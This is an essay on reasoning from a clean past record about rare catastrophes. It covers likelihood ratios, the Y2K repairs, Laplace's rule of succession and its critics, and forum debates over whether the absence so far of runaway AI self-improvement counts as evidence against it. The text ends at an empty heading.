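# The tiger-repelling rock and the sunrise problem: what a clean past record says about rare catastrophes

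## The rock, the sunrise and the argument about self-improving machines

The tiger-repelling rock is a stock example of reading too much into the fact that something bad has not happened. It comes from "Much Apu About Nothing", an episode of *The Simpsons* that first aired on 5 May 1996. After a single bear wanders into Springfield, the residents demand and get a lavish Bear Patrol. Homer Simpson sees no bears and concludes that the patrol works. His daughter Lisa replies that by his reasoning she could claim that a rock she has picked up keeps tigers away. When he asks how the rock works, she says that it doesn't and is "just a stupid rock", but she points out that there are no tigers around, and Homer offers to buy it.

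A clean record, meaning a stretch of observation in which nobody has seen the event in question, does not show whether a safeguard worked or there was never any danger. People may be tempted to draw either conclusion. Homer sees no bears and concludes that the patrol works. Someone else could conclude that the town never had a bear problem and should stop paying for the patrol. Neither conclusion follows, because Homer would see the same empty street whether the patrol was turning bears away or there were none to turn away.

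Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about scepticism, starts from this scene in *How To Prove Prevention Works* (2024) and compares it with the millennium bug. Much old software stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Governments and firms spent between $300 billion and $500 billion on repairs, and the predicted disasters did not happen. Some people credited the repairs, while others said the money had gone on a non-problem. The absence of disasters could not settle the matter, but Novella thinks other evidence does. Programmers understood the fault completely, and when they simulated the change of date, computers crashed. Measles vaccination can be tested by comparison, since cases drop sharply in each country that introduces the vaccine and rise again where uptake falls. A doomsday cult that credits its faith with averting the end of the world has no such evidence.

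When people apply the joke about the rock to other dangers, they overlook that everyone who laughs at it is already sure, correctly, that Springfield has no tigers. Part of the joke, as Novella points out, is that there is no reason to expect a tiger nearby. People's confidence that there are no tigers comes from knowing where tigers live. Homer's glance at the street adds nothing to it, but that doesn't make it a mistake to expect no tigers.

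In the sunrise problem, by contrast, a clean record does seem to be good evidence. The problem is how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day on record, or more generally, that any long unbroken run will continue. Richard Price raised it in 1763, when he presented Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later supplied a formula in which each further sunrise makes the next one more probable. Hardly anyone would say that ten thousand sunrises are no better as evidence than the absence of tigers around Lisa's rock, but it is difficult to tell which of the two a given record resembles.

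### Some terms, and a mouse

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her kitchen has a mouse. This is her *prior*, the probability she gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. She leaves a biscuit on the floor overnight and finds it whole in the morning. She estimates that a mouse would leave the biscuit alone one night in five, and that the biscuit would certainly survive if there were no mouse. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. Here it is one fifth, so her *posterior*, the probability she should give the mouse after seeing the evidence, is one in six. If the ratio had been close to 1, finding the biscuit whole would have barely changed her estimate.

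The biscuit was informative only because the mouse could have got at it. A night with the biscuit on the floor is an *exposure*, an occasion on which the event could have happened if the danger were real. Even a month of nights with the biscuit shut in a tin would give her no evidence, because none of them is an exposure. She also had to be able to notice if the biscuit had been nibbled. If she only glances from the doorway without her glasses, she may miss a nibbled edge. Her *detection probability*, the chance that she would have noticed the event or a trace of it, is then low, and the ratio rises back towards 1.

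The absence of tigers is no evidence that Lisa's rock works, because the rock was never tested. No tiger could have walked down the street, so an empty street is equally probable whether the rock works or not, however long the family watches. The sun, by contrast, could fail to rise on any morning, and everyone would notice if it did.

### The argument in steps

The dispute about AI concerns runaway self-improvement, a process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, beyond human control of the rate. Many writers call it an intelligence explosion, and internet forums have long called it "FOOM" or a takeoff. Sceptics count its absence in their favour. The reply has the same shape as Lisa's:

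1. Nobody has observed runaway self-improvement.
2. If it were possible under later conditions, the record so far would very probably be just as clean, because people would notice the first instance only once it happened.
3. So the record barely favours the view that it will not happen.

Premise 1 is safe as long as "runaway" is used in its full sense. AI that speeds up its developers' work falls short of that, and how much it has done so is a separate question. Premise 2 is a claim about a likelihood ratio. If "very probably" means 95 per cent, the ratio is 0.95, and a person who put the danger at 10 per cent before considering the record should put it at about 9.5 per cent afterwards. The argument depends on premise 2, which the rest of the text tests. Premise 2 would fail if weaker machines had already had real chances to run away, or if a runaway process had to leave early signs that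 people would have noticed.

A ratio near 1 leaves people with roughly the probability they started from, whether that was one in two or one in a million. A clean record can't raise that probability, because a world without the danger is certain to have a clean record. People who show that the record is weak evidence of safety therefore still need a separate reason to worry about the danger.

### How the forums argued it

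Versions of this exchange are easy to find on the early AI-risk forums, usually with the steps left out. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a 2010 post about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a sceptical user asked for the data behind the institute's estimates and compared its reasoning to a castle in the air. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, told him to imagine one reality in which people build AIs that do not take off and another in which the AIs do, and ask which makes more sense. This reply rightly compares two hypotheses, but it compares only their prior plausibility and uses no observations.

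The reply under *the curve of capability* came closer to the point. The user rwallace had argued there that each doubling of resources tends to bring the same gain in capability and that another takeoff was very unlikely. When rwallace asked what would convince a reader who still doubted this, the reader said he was open to ordinary evidence. He stated the hypothesis that there would be no more takeoffs and asked how the world would look different if it were true. He was asking for a likelihood ratio, which is 1 if nobody can name a difference.

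Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), collected objections of this kind in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* and answered them. One came from the chip-industry executive T. J. Rodgers, who likened what he called the singularity to extraterrestrial life, saying that if it were there, we would have seen it by now. Muehlhauser answers only "Not true", which restates premise 2 and is not much of an argument. An empty sky counts against aliens to the extent that they have had ample time to appear and we could see their works from here. Rodgers needed the same to hold for self-improving software, but by 2011 it had had only a few decades, on machines far weaker than the ones the theory was about.

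When a commenter called MileyCyrus complained that there was too much theory and too little empirical evidence, Muehlhauser answered more candidly. He pointed to an existing paper whose evidence he called old and incomplete, promised further work, and said that even this would not be enough. A later essay, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, still gives the lack of strong evidence as the core reason experts disagree.

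Others in the 2011 thread asked for milestones. A user called Shmi wrote that a prediction several decades out, with no clear milestones along the way, is equivalent to a wild guess. Another user offered a list that included programs able to handle questions in ordinary language. A third, orthonormal, replied that poor language skills were not strong evidence that AI was far off, because a "seed AI", a starting program able to improve itself, might add language only after several rounds of improvement. This reply extends the defence to account for the absence of warning signs as well as the absence of the danger itself. Each such extension makes the clean record weaker evidence against the theory, but also means the theory predicts less.

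In the same thread, the user antigonus distinguished criticisms that aim to show an intelligence explosion is unlikely from those that only undermine the case for one, and so move the posterior back towards the prior. The reply about the rock similarly undermines the case against an explosion. It removes one of the sceptic's reasons for confidence but gives no reason to expect an explosion.

The economist Bryan Caplan put the sceptic's case bluntly on Econlib (2013). He wrote that observation is a better teacher than imagination, and that among actual creatures he saw no clear tendency for the intelligent ones to make themselves more intelligent. High-IQ adults typically stay as they are, he argued, even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence. He would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. Caplan was relying on a great many cases in which he thought self-improvement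 should have happened, not just on its absence. Several commenters denied that these cases counted as exposures, in the sense used above, because people have no good way to rewrite their own brains, whereas a program with access to its source code can alter itself.

A commenter named Luke asked him whether he would have said the same about the first atom bomb, or fled Hiroshima. The example illustrates premise 2 well, because there had been no man-made nuclear explosions before July 1945, and that clean record was no guide to what came next. But the physicists who expected an explosion had laboratory measurements of fission to go on. The argument about self-improving machines relies on a theory of self-improvement instead, so the analogy is only as good as that theory.

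The following month, two mathematicians in Sweden disagreed about whether theory could support claims that had not been tested against data. David Sumpter had called talk of an intelligence explosion nonsense because science tests its models against data. In *No nonsense*, Olle Haggstrom (2013) agreed that nobody could yet directly test whether an explosion was likely around 2100, but denied that this made the question unscientific. He gave the extreme example of immersing a newborn in fuming nitric acid for thirty minutes. As far as he knew, nobody had ever tried it, so the record contains no such deaths, yet chemistry and physiology leave no doubt about the outcome. He called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion and did not claim anything like that certainty for it.

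In the same post, Haggstrom trusted an unbroken record. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all sixteen of his attempts and put his chance of finishing the next at about 0.97. Sumpter accepted that inference in the comments, because a model tested on Haggstrom and many runners like him connects the past races to the next one. He could find no such model for an intelligence explosion. He could think of many plausible models, some of which predicted an explosion and some of which did not, but all had parameters he could not estimate. That objection applies to confident reassurance as much as to confident alarm, and Sumpter himself said that he did not know whether an explosion would come.

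If the record so far counts for little, a sceptic may fairly ask when it will begin to count. In *Can AI going FOOM be "surprised" and revised*, a user asked how data could ever surprise believers in explosive self-improvement. One reply said it would be evidence against a takeoff if an AI of human intelligence or slightly above did not go on to improve itself enough to change the world drastically. Premise 2 therefore protects the theory only until such machines exist. The questioner was not much reassured. He compared predicting upheaval within a few years of the first smarter-than-human AI to predicting that the world will end shortly after astronomers find an antimatter asteroid on course to hit it.

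*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* put the demand in terms of a curve showing how a person's probability for a takeoff within the next ten years changes over time. The curve may rise from one decade to the next because technology keeps getting better. The question is whether, if no takeoff comes, there is a date at which it starts to fall. A reply compared the problem to searching for something that may not exist. When someone searches a desk for a lost letter, each empty drawer can raise the chance that the letter is in the next one while lowering the chance that it is in the desk at all. The same clean record can therefore reasonably make a person more nervous about the coming decade and less convinced that a takeoff is possible. This pattern would not hold under Premise 2, which implies that almost none of the drawers opened so far could have held the letter,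 so finding them empty hardly changes either probability.

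## When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false, as one line of algebra shows.

Call the hypothesis H and the observation E. In the kitchen, H would be that there is a mouse, and E would be a nibbled biscuit. P(H) is the probability of H beforehand, P(H|E) is its probability once someone has seen E, and P(H|not E) is its probability once someone has looked and not seen E. Before anyone looks, P(H) has to equal the average of the two later values, each weighted by the chance of arriving at it:

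P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

An average lies between the values that go into it. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, then P(H|E) is above P(H), so P(H|not E) must be below it. (This assumes that E might or might not have turned up. If there was no chance of E, its absence teaches nobody anything.) Rearranging the equation gives the size of the fall:

P(H) − P(H|not E) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(H|E) − P(H)]

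The absence of evidence E may lower the probability of hypothesis H only slightly. Suppose H has a probability of 50%, and E would raise it to 100% but has only a 1% chance of appearing. If E doesn't appear, the probability of H falls by 50 percentage points times 1/99, or about half a point.

Yudkowsky, in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), applied the result to a case from a book by Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, testified at a congressional hearing about the supposed threat from Japanese Americans. A questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that a secret fifth column was saving itself for a single blow. Yudkowsky objects that a fifth column might well hold back, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely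 if there is no fifth column. The absence of sabotage therefore had to lower the probability that one existed, if only slightly.

Some commenters tried to defend Warren by distinguishing two kinds of saboteur. Suppose he assigned a probability of one third each to no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs acting alone, and a disciplined organisation waiting for its moment. If scattered saboteurs would certainly have acted by February, the lack of sabotage rules them out, and the other two probabilities rise to a half each. The organisation becomes more probable, but the probability that there are any saboteurs falls from two thirds to a half. By the same reasoning, though, a few small fires would have been evidence against an organisation, and one commenter strongly doubted that Warren would have seen them that way.

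The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because it is often nearly right. Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 article by the geologist Thomas Sheppard, who credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Sheppard thought glaciers had carried certain foreign boulders into England. His opponent, who thought Danish pirates had brought them as anchors, asked where the glacier had left its moraine, the bank of debris that should have formed at its front. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. If the sea had once covered the land, he wrote, it should have left traces in innumerable places, and he could find hardly any. The two arguments are compatible, because one moraine is easier to lose than the traces of a sea over a whole country. In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober put the point in terms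 of probability. On his reading, people who repeat the slogan mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence, and they treat very weak evidence as none.

### A tiger across the river

How weak it is depends on three numbers. Let n be the number of exposures, p the probability that the event happens on any one of them if the danger is real, and d the detection probability. The chance of seeing the event on a given exposure is then p × d, and the chance of seeing nothing is 1 − pd. If the exposures are independent, the chance of seeing nothing on all of them is

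(1 − pd)^n

If the danger is not real, a clean record is certain, leaving false alarms aside. The expression is therefore also the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the people of a village think there is a 50% chance that a tiger has moved into the district. If it has, it passes the village on 5% of nights, and the watchman notices it 80% of those times. The chance of a sighting on any given night, pd, is then 0.04, so the probability of a quiet night is 0.96 if there is a tiger and 1 if there isn't. The first quiet night lowers the villagers' estimate only from 50% to 49%. After fifty quiet nights, the likelihood ratio is 0.96^50, or about 0.13, and the probability of a tiger is 0.13 / 1.13, or about 11.5%, which gives the villagers good reason to relax.

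If a second watchman sleeps through most of his shift and notices only 0.8% of passing tigers, the ratio after fifty quiet nights is 0.9996^50, or about 0.98, and the posterior is 49.5%. He would need about 5,100 quiet nights, or fourteen years, to provide as much reassurance as the first watchman did in fifty.

In the final case, the watchman is good again, but any tiger is on the far bank of a river that it cannot cross until the water freezes. All fifty nights fall in autumn, before the freeze, so p is zero every night, the ratio is exactly 1, and the posterior stays at 50%. The quiet nights are not evidence against a tiger, because the villagers were never exposed to one. The same is true of a clean record for any danger that begins only at some threshold, if that threshold has not yet been reached.

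The calculation assumes that p is known, which it rarely is for something that has never happened; Laplace's rule is one way to handle this. It also assumes that the nights are independent. Suppose instead that the 80% figure means the watchman is perfect with probability 0.8 and blind with probability 0.2. His average detection rate is the same as before, but if he is blind, he is blind every night. The ratio after fifty nights is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95^50, or about 0.26, and the posterior is 21% instead of 11.5%. More nights hardly help, because the ratio can never fall below 0.2, which keeps the posterior above one in six. A long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence when a single fault could have hidden every event.

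People can also disagree about how large d is. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober, Strevens (2008) imagines an expedition that digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. If it finds one, the form existed. If it finds none, everyone agrees that this counts against the form's existence, but how strongly depends on how the animal lived, how often such animals fossilised and whether the diggers chose the right place. Geologists can disagree about these factors, so one may conclude that the form probably never existed and another that nobody has looked nearly hard enough. Strevens therefore takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence.

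Strevens is right that agreeing on the direction of an update is not much use without agreeing on its size, but rough agreement on the size is often enough. If everyone in the village accepts that the watchman notices between half and nine tenths of passing tigers, and that his misses are independent, then after fifty quiet nights anyone with a 50% prior must lower it to between 22% and 9%.

Sometimes there is independent evidence about d. The Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* defends the inference that there is no monster in Loch Ness, because people have searched so much that someone would have found it. A reader objected that people had long denied the existence of large deep-sea squids on the same grounds, but conceded that the loch is far smaller than the oceans and has been searched far more thoroughly. In a subtler case that Brewer describes, the geologist Robert Stern argues that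 the present episode of plate tectonics began less than about a billion years ago, partly because older strata lack certain rocks that form where one plate slides under another. His opponents say that the older rocks may have eroded away. Stern answers that erosion would have affected the various kinds of rock differently, so their abundances should have diverged, but they rise and fall together.

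Brewer argues that geologists should treat absence as evidence of absence even when they didn't much expect to find traces, because doing so prompts inquiries like this one. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reduce the likelihood ratio.

### Back to the prior

The autumn villagers keep their prior of 50%, which was presumably based on tracks or a missing goat. Springfield's residents likewise keep theirs, which was close to zero.

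The argument then has to be about the prior. Warren read the absence of evidence as a sign of danger, but others make the opposite error and read it as a sign of safety, on the grounds that nobody knows what will happen. Tyler Cowen, an economist who blogs at Marginal Revolution, argued that no one can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology, and that no one did so for printing or fossil fuels. He called extinction through AI a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and said we should take the plunge. Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduced the argument to the claim that we have no idea how things will go, therefore they will be fine.

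Alexander came up with three stronger versions of the argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill off humanity, so anyone who expects it needs a strong argument. Alexander asks what the base rate would be for a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One can count a hundred major inventions since farming that have not killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero, or about a dozen times that a more intelligent species has arisen from an older one and wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100%. The printing press could not have killed everyone under any circumstances, so its failure to do so is no guide to a machine that might. But the succession of early humans is not obviously a closer match to a computer program, and Alexander offers it only to show how easily one can get a different base rate by choosing different past cases.

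Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one of many possibilities and so deserves only a small share of the probability. By that method, anyone could make the estimated risk from the starship as low as they liked by listing more things the aliens might want. Or perhaps he meant that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors found no studies of whether it spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it did, even though d was zero because nobody had looked.

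These replies are good, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is not much better than the rules he attacks. He says you should give a statement a 50% probability if you know nothing about it. That can't hold in general, because three mutually exclusive statements can't each have a probability of 50%. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, which was his complaint about the aliens. He also doesn't answer Cowen's point that destruction is easier to describe than a future whose parts all fit together, so people who argue about the subject for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. If Cowen is right, people should lower the priors they reach this way, though it is unclear by how much. Ignorance about AI does not by itself support a low or a high estimate of the risk.

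### Who gets the credit for a quiet night

A clean record is harder to interpret when people have taken precautions. Suppose the villagers built a fence before the fifty nights began, and it either keeps tigers away completely or does nothing. They start with a 50% chance that there is no tiger, 25% that there is a tiger and the fence works, and 25% that there is a tiger and the fence is useless. Fifty quiet nights under the good watchman are certain in the first two cases and have a probability of 0.13 in the third. After those nights, the chances are roughly 64% for no tiger, 32% for a tiger and a working fence, and 4% for a tiger and a useless fence.

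The villagers can now nearly rule out the possibility that there is a tiger and the fence is useless. But "no tiger" was twice as probable as "the fence works" when they started. That ratio is the same now and will be the same after a thousand quiet nights. To tell which is true, they need to observe a village without a fence or take theirs down for a while.

The measles figures in *How To Prove Prevention Works* are a comparison of this kind. Novella adds that one comparison may mislead, but that several that only make sense together are much harder to explain away. For example, the risk of lung cancer rises with how long and how heavily people smoke, differs between filtered and unfiltered cigarettes, and falls over time after people quit.

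The year 2000 repairs are harder to test, because the date changed only once and almost everyone had prepared to some extent. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's preparations, drew Homer's conclusion within weeks, saying that the smooth date change was a sign that the repairs had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor, according to USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported that Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional hearing on the subject, argued that federal spending could not have been wasteful because private companies had also spent heavily, and their boards would not have permitted waste. But both groups had made repairs, so comparing them can't show whether the repairs were needed, and both would have overspent if they had been gripped by the same scare.

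Critics made a more useful comparison with places that had done little to prepare. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), judged that most of the money spent was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. The comparison is stronger because forecasters had said in advance what they expected. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that the dominant view in 1999 predicted dire results outside the English-speaking world. Governments told travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia and withdrew non-essential embassy staff, and many people expected large numbers of small businesses to fail. The first of January passed quietly in those places as well.

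The widest comparison comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body under United Nations auspices that had helped governments prepare. Its index of spending in fifty countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Critics noted that the results were about the same everywhere. If Bulgaria was really unprotected, the similar results are strong evidence that Sweden needed little protection.

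The Center answered that the gap in repairs was much smaller than the gap in spending. Countries that depended more on computers had spent proportionately more, and some countries' costs were harder to see. Above all, the work had become cheaper. In 1996, estimates for repairing business software were $1 to $2 a line, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also look up which equipment others had found faulty and leave the rest alone. At those prices, a dollar spent late paid for tens of times as much repair as one spent early.

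*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) describes what happened in the countries that worried people most. Italy appointed a coordinator only in late 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. When he asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him they had already made them. Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities without anyone telling the government. In Russia and Ukraine, some power stations did have date faults in their automatic systems, so staff ran the stations by hand while American and European engineers helped repair essential equipment.

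Explanations offered after a failed forecast deserve some suspicion, particularly when they come from people who had worked on the problem, but this one has better support than most. Umpleby reports that in the autumn of 1999, American officials deciding whether to evacuate their citizens noticed that the multinationals seemed unworried. They asked why and learned that the local utilities were in good shape. By November they expected few serious disruptions and decided against evacuation. Even so, the complete absence of trouble in Russia and Ukraine surprised those who had worked on the repairs there.

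Exposure and detection were both lower than they appeared. Operators shut down much equipment on New Year's Eve, and by one report electricity use was a third of normal, so when some power equipment failed, other plants could cover for it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The missing reports make the record less reliable for small faults but hardly affect it for the catastrophes people had feared, such as a national blackout, which would have been noticed anyway.

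The committee concluded that the United States had been right to spend about $100 billion. Its own report contains the best evidence that the danger was smaller than people had thought, and that evidence came from tests before the date change, not from the quiet afterwards. In late 1998 and early 1999, projections put the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, at 2 to 3 per cent. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. By then organisations had spent much of the money.

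The quiet in Italy and Bulgaria should therefore lower our estimate of how bad things would have been without repairs, but by less than the critics supposed. The critics also can't count each country as independent evidence, because the same multinationals and cheap tools may have protected many of them at once. The comparison supports Quiggin most strongly on the later, more precautionary spending. It can't show that doing nothing would have been safe, because even Italy's utilities had made repairs.

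Almost ten years after Y2K, Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* quoted Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on the preparations. He guessed that 80 to 90 per cent of the money had been well spent. Slate could not check his guess because the government had shown no interest in investigating afterwards. A few large organisations could have settled much of the question at the time by leaving a random selection of their less important machines unrepaired.

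## Laplace's rule and the probability of something that has never happened

The villagers could work out how strong the evidence from fifty quiet nights was because they had a figure for p, the chance that a tiger in the district would pass on any given night, which was 5%. Nobody has such a figure for an event that has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession doesn't need one. It assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event happening on the next trial if it hasn't happened in n trials. People still use the rule this way. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, presented it in a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford as a simple way to set a prior for unprecedented events.

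### From Hume to Laplace

David Hume, in books published in 1739 and 1748, asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. Bread had always nourished him, but he could not see why it followed that other bread would nourish him at another time. He accepted that people draw such conclusions, but he could not find the reasoning that leads from the past cases to the next one, and he asked others to show it to him. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) also traces the sunrise question to Hume.

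In his appendix to Bayes's essay, Richard Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world who loses sight of the sun on his first night and has no idea whether he will see it again. Price calculated that after one return, the odds are 3 to 1 that the sun's chance of returning each time is better than even. These odds roughly double with every return, so after a million returns they are enormous. But the person can be sure that the chance is better than even without knowing how high it is. After a million returns, it is still slightly more likely than not that the true odds on the next sunrise are no better than 1.6 million to 1.

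Price also warned that no finite number of returns could make the newcomer certain, and that the calculation supposed "a previous total ignorance of nature". Someone who has already learned that nature is mostly regular may reasonably come to strongly expect the same result again after one or two trials.

Laplace took up the problem in 1774 and gave his figure for the sunrise in the *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* of 1814. Price had asked how sure one could be that the chance of a sunrise was above some level, whereas Laplace wanted the probability of the next sunrise. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years earlier, counted 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Buffon had earlier put the doubt at 1 in 2ⁿ after n days, which is close to the right answer to Price's question but far too small for Laplace's.

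Right after giving the odds, Laplace wrote that they would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons and saw that nothing at present could interfere with it. Critics still ridiculed the figure. Zabell (1989) traces the debate over the rule from Bayes to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti.

### The derivation

Suppose that anyone would notice the event if it happened, so that the detection probability is 1. The rule then needs three premises:

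1. The event has the same chance, p, on every trial, and nobody knows what p is.
2. Given p, the trials are independent, so the result of one makes no difference to the others.
3. Before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.

If p were known, the probability of n clean trials would be (1 − p)^n. Since it is unknown, we average this over all the values p might have:

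P(n clean trials) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The same calculation for n + 1 clean trials gives 1/(n + 2). To find the probability that the next trial is clean, given that the first n were, divide the second result by the first:

[1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The event has the remaining probability, 1/(n + 2).

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule from billiard balls, without calculus. A ball rolls across a table, and its distance from the left edge when it stops sets p. Each trial is another ball, and the event happens if that ball stops to the left of the first one. After n trials without the event, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1. Whatever order those balls are in, the next ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the new order. Only the leftmost place is to the left of the first ball, so the probability of the event is 1/(n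 + 2).

By the same method, the probability that the next m trials are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to one half when m is n + 1. Under the rule, any clean run therefore has an even chance of lasting about as long again.

### Attacking the premises

The rule assumes that the chance of the event is the same in every trial, which is easy to doubt. Some people have applied the rule to the arrival of human-level AI, counting each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial. This assumes that a year of work on 1950s computers had the same chance of success as last year.

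De Finetti showed that a judgement called exchangeability can replace the first two premises, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. A person judges a series exchangeable if she gives any sequence of results the same probability as every reshuffling of it. If she would do so however long the series became, she has to reason exactly as if there were a constant unknown chance p, but she need not believe that p is a real feature of the world. She does have to regard early and late trials as interchangeable, and someone who expects the danger to grow with technology will refuse to do that.

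John D. Norton, a philosopher of science, notes that Laplace also assumed the sunrises to be independent. They aren't, because the same spinning Earth produces all of them, and if the sun failed to rise on Tuesday, the odds for Wednesday would change. That flaw does no harm here, because the calculation stops at the first failure. Causes shared by successive trials also change the answer little. Suppose that whatever keeps the peace between nuclear powers changes only every seven years or so, so that 77 quiet years amount to eleven trials. The rule then gives war a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%, in the next seven years. Counting each year as a trial gives 7/85, or 8.2%, for the same period. The two figures are close because either way the rule amounts to expecting the run to last about as long again.

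Most of the criticism concerns the uniform prior. Under it, a chance below 1 in 10,000 is only as probable as a chance between 0.3456 and 0.3457. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that many processes succeed only in rare edge cases, so very small chances deserve more weight than that. Also, a prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over odds or the logarithm of the odds. A commenter on the piece observed that the usual case for the uniform prior assumes there is something special about probabilities rather than the other two scales.

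The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys devised a prior in 1946 that avoids this dependence on scale. For a clean record it gives the event a probability of 1/(2n + 2), about half of Laplace's figure. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that are both supposed to express ignorance should give different answers from the same data. They propose a method that needs no prior and starts from how compatible each value of p is with the record. Its estimates mostly fall between those of Laplace and Jeffreys. To get a single figure, however, they still have to judge how heavily to penalise errors of different sizes. The choice between Laplace and Jeffreys also makes only a modest difference. After 77 clean trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/79 and Jeffreys's prior gives 1/156.

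### An even chance in the first year

Tom Davidson, who has studied the use of the rule in forecasting AI, makes the simpler objection that it gives the event a probability of one half when n is 0. By the rule, the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, had an even chance of collapsing in its first year. There was also an even chance of nuclear war in the year after the Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons in 1949. We know without a record that these figures are too high, because engineers design towers to stand and great powers do not fight all-out wars every other year.

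The rule starts without this knowledge, and a longer record only partly makes up for the omission. After 23 years without a collapse, the rule still gives the Gherkin a 1 in 25 chance of falling down in the following year. Davidson finds that people who apply the rule to unprecedented events nearly always overestimate their probability.

The one half also depends on what counts as a trial. If the trials are years, the event has a probability of 1/2 in the first year. If they are days, it has a probability of 1/2 on the first day, then 1/3 on the second if the first was clean, and so on. The chance of getting through the whole year is

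1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 365/366 = 1/366

so the event has a probability of 365/366 in the same first year. The two answers describe the same year and the same ignorance, and differ only in the calendar.

This discrepancy shrinks as the record grows. After 77 clean years, counting in years gives a probability of 1/79 for the next year, and counting in days gives 1/78. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) suggests a modification that removes the discrepancy. It gives an event that has not happened in T years a probability of t/(T + t) of happening in the next t years, whatever unit of time is used. For the 77-year record, this is also 1/78 for the next year. But when T is 0, the formula makes the event certain, so it doesn't help at the start, where Davidson's complaint is strongest.

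Davidson's own repair is to choose the first-period probability on purpose. He replaces the uniform prior with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that two numbers, a and b, control. They work roughly like a past events and b past clean trials added to the record before it begins. The event's probability on the first trial is a/(a + b), and after n clean trials it is

a/(a + b + n)

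Setting both numbers to 1 gives Laplace's rule. If we keep a at 1 and write M for 1 + b, the probability becomes 1/(n + M), and in the first period it is 1/M. (Davidson prints the denominator as n + M + 2, but that would make the first-period probability 1/(M + 2), which is not what he intends.)

For nuclear war, Davidson suggests basing M on how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war, and uses M = 50 as an illustration. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war with each other. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/79 for such a war in the next year, and Davidson's gives 1/127.

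The repair also makes the result nearly the same whether one counts in years or months. A first-year probability of 1/50 means about 1/600 in the first month, so someone counting in months would set M to 600. After 924 clean months, the probability of war in the next twelve is 1/128, almost the same as the 1/127 from counting in years. The starting date is still a matter of judgement, and Davidson recommends averaging over several plausible ones. The choice matters little here, since counting from 1945 would change 1/127 only to 1/131.

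The choice of M builds in part of the answer, but Laplace's rule also makes that choice by setting M to 2. How much the choice matters depends on the length of the record. Davidson thinks the plain rule may be good enough for estimating how long Christianity will last, because the main reason to expect it to last is that it has already lasted 2,000 years. By contrast, someone who put the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 1 in 1,000 would now have lowered it only to 1 in 1,077, after 77 years without one.

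### Room for "never"

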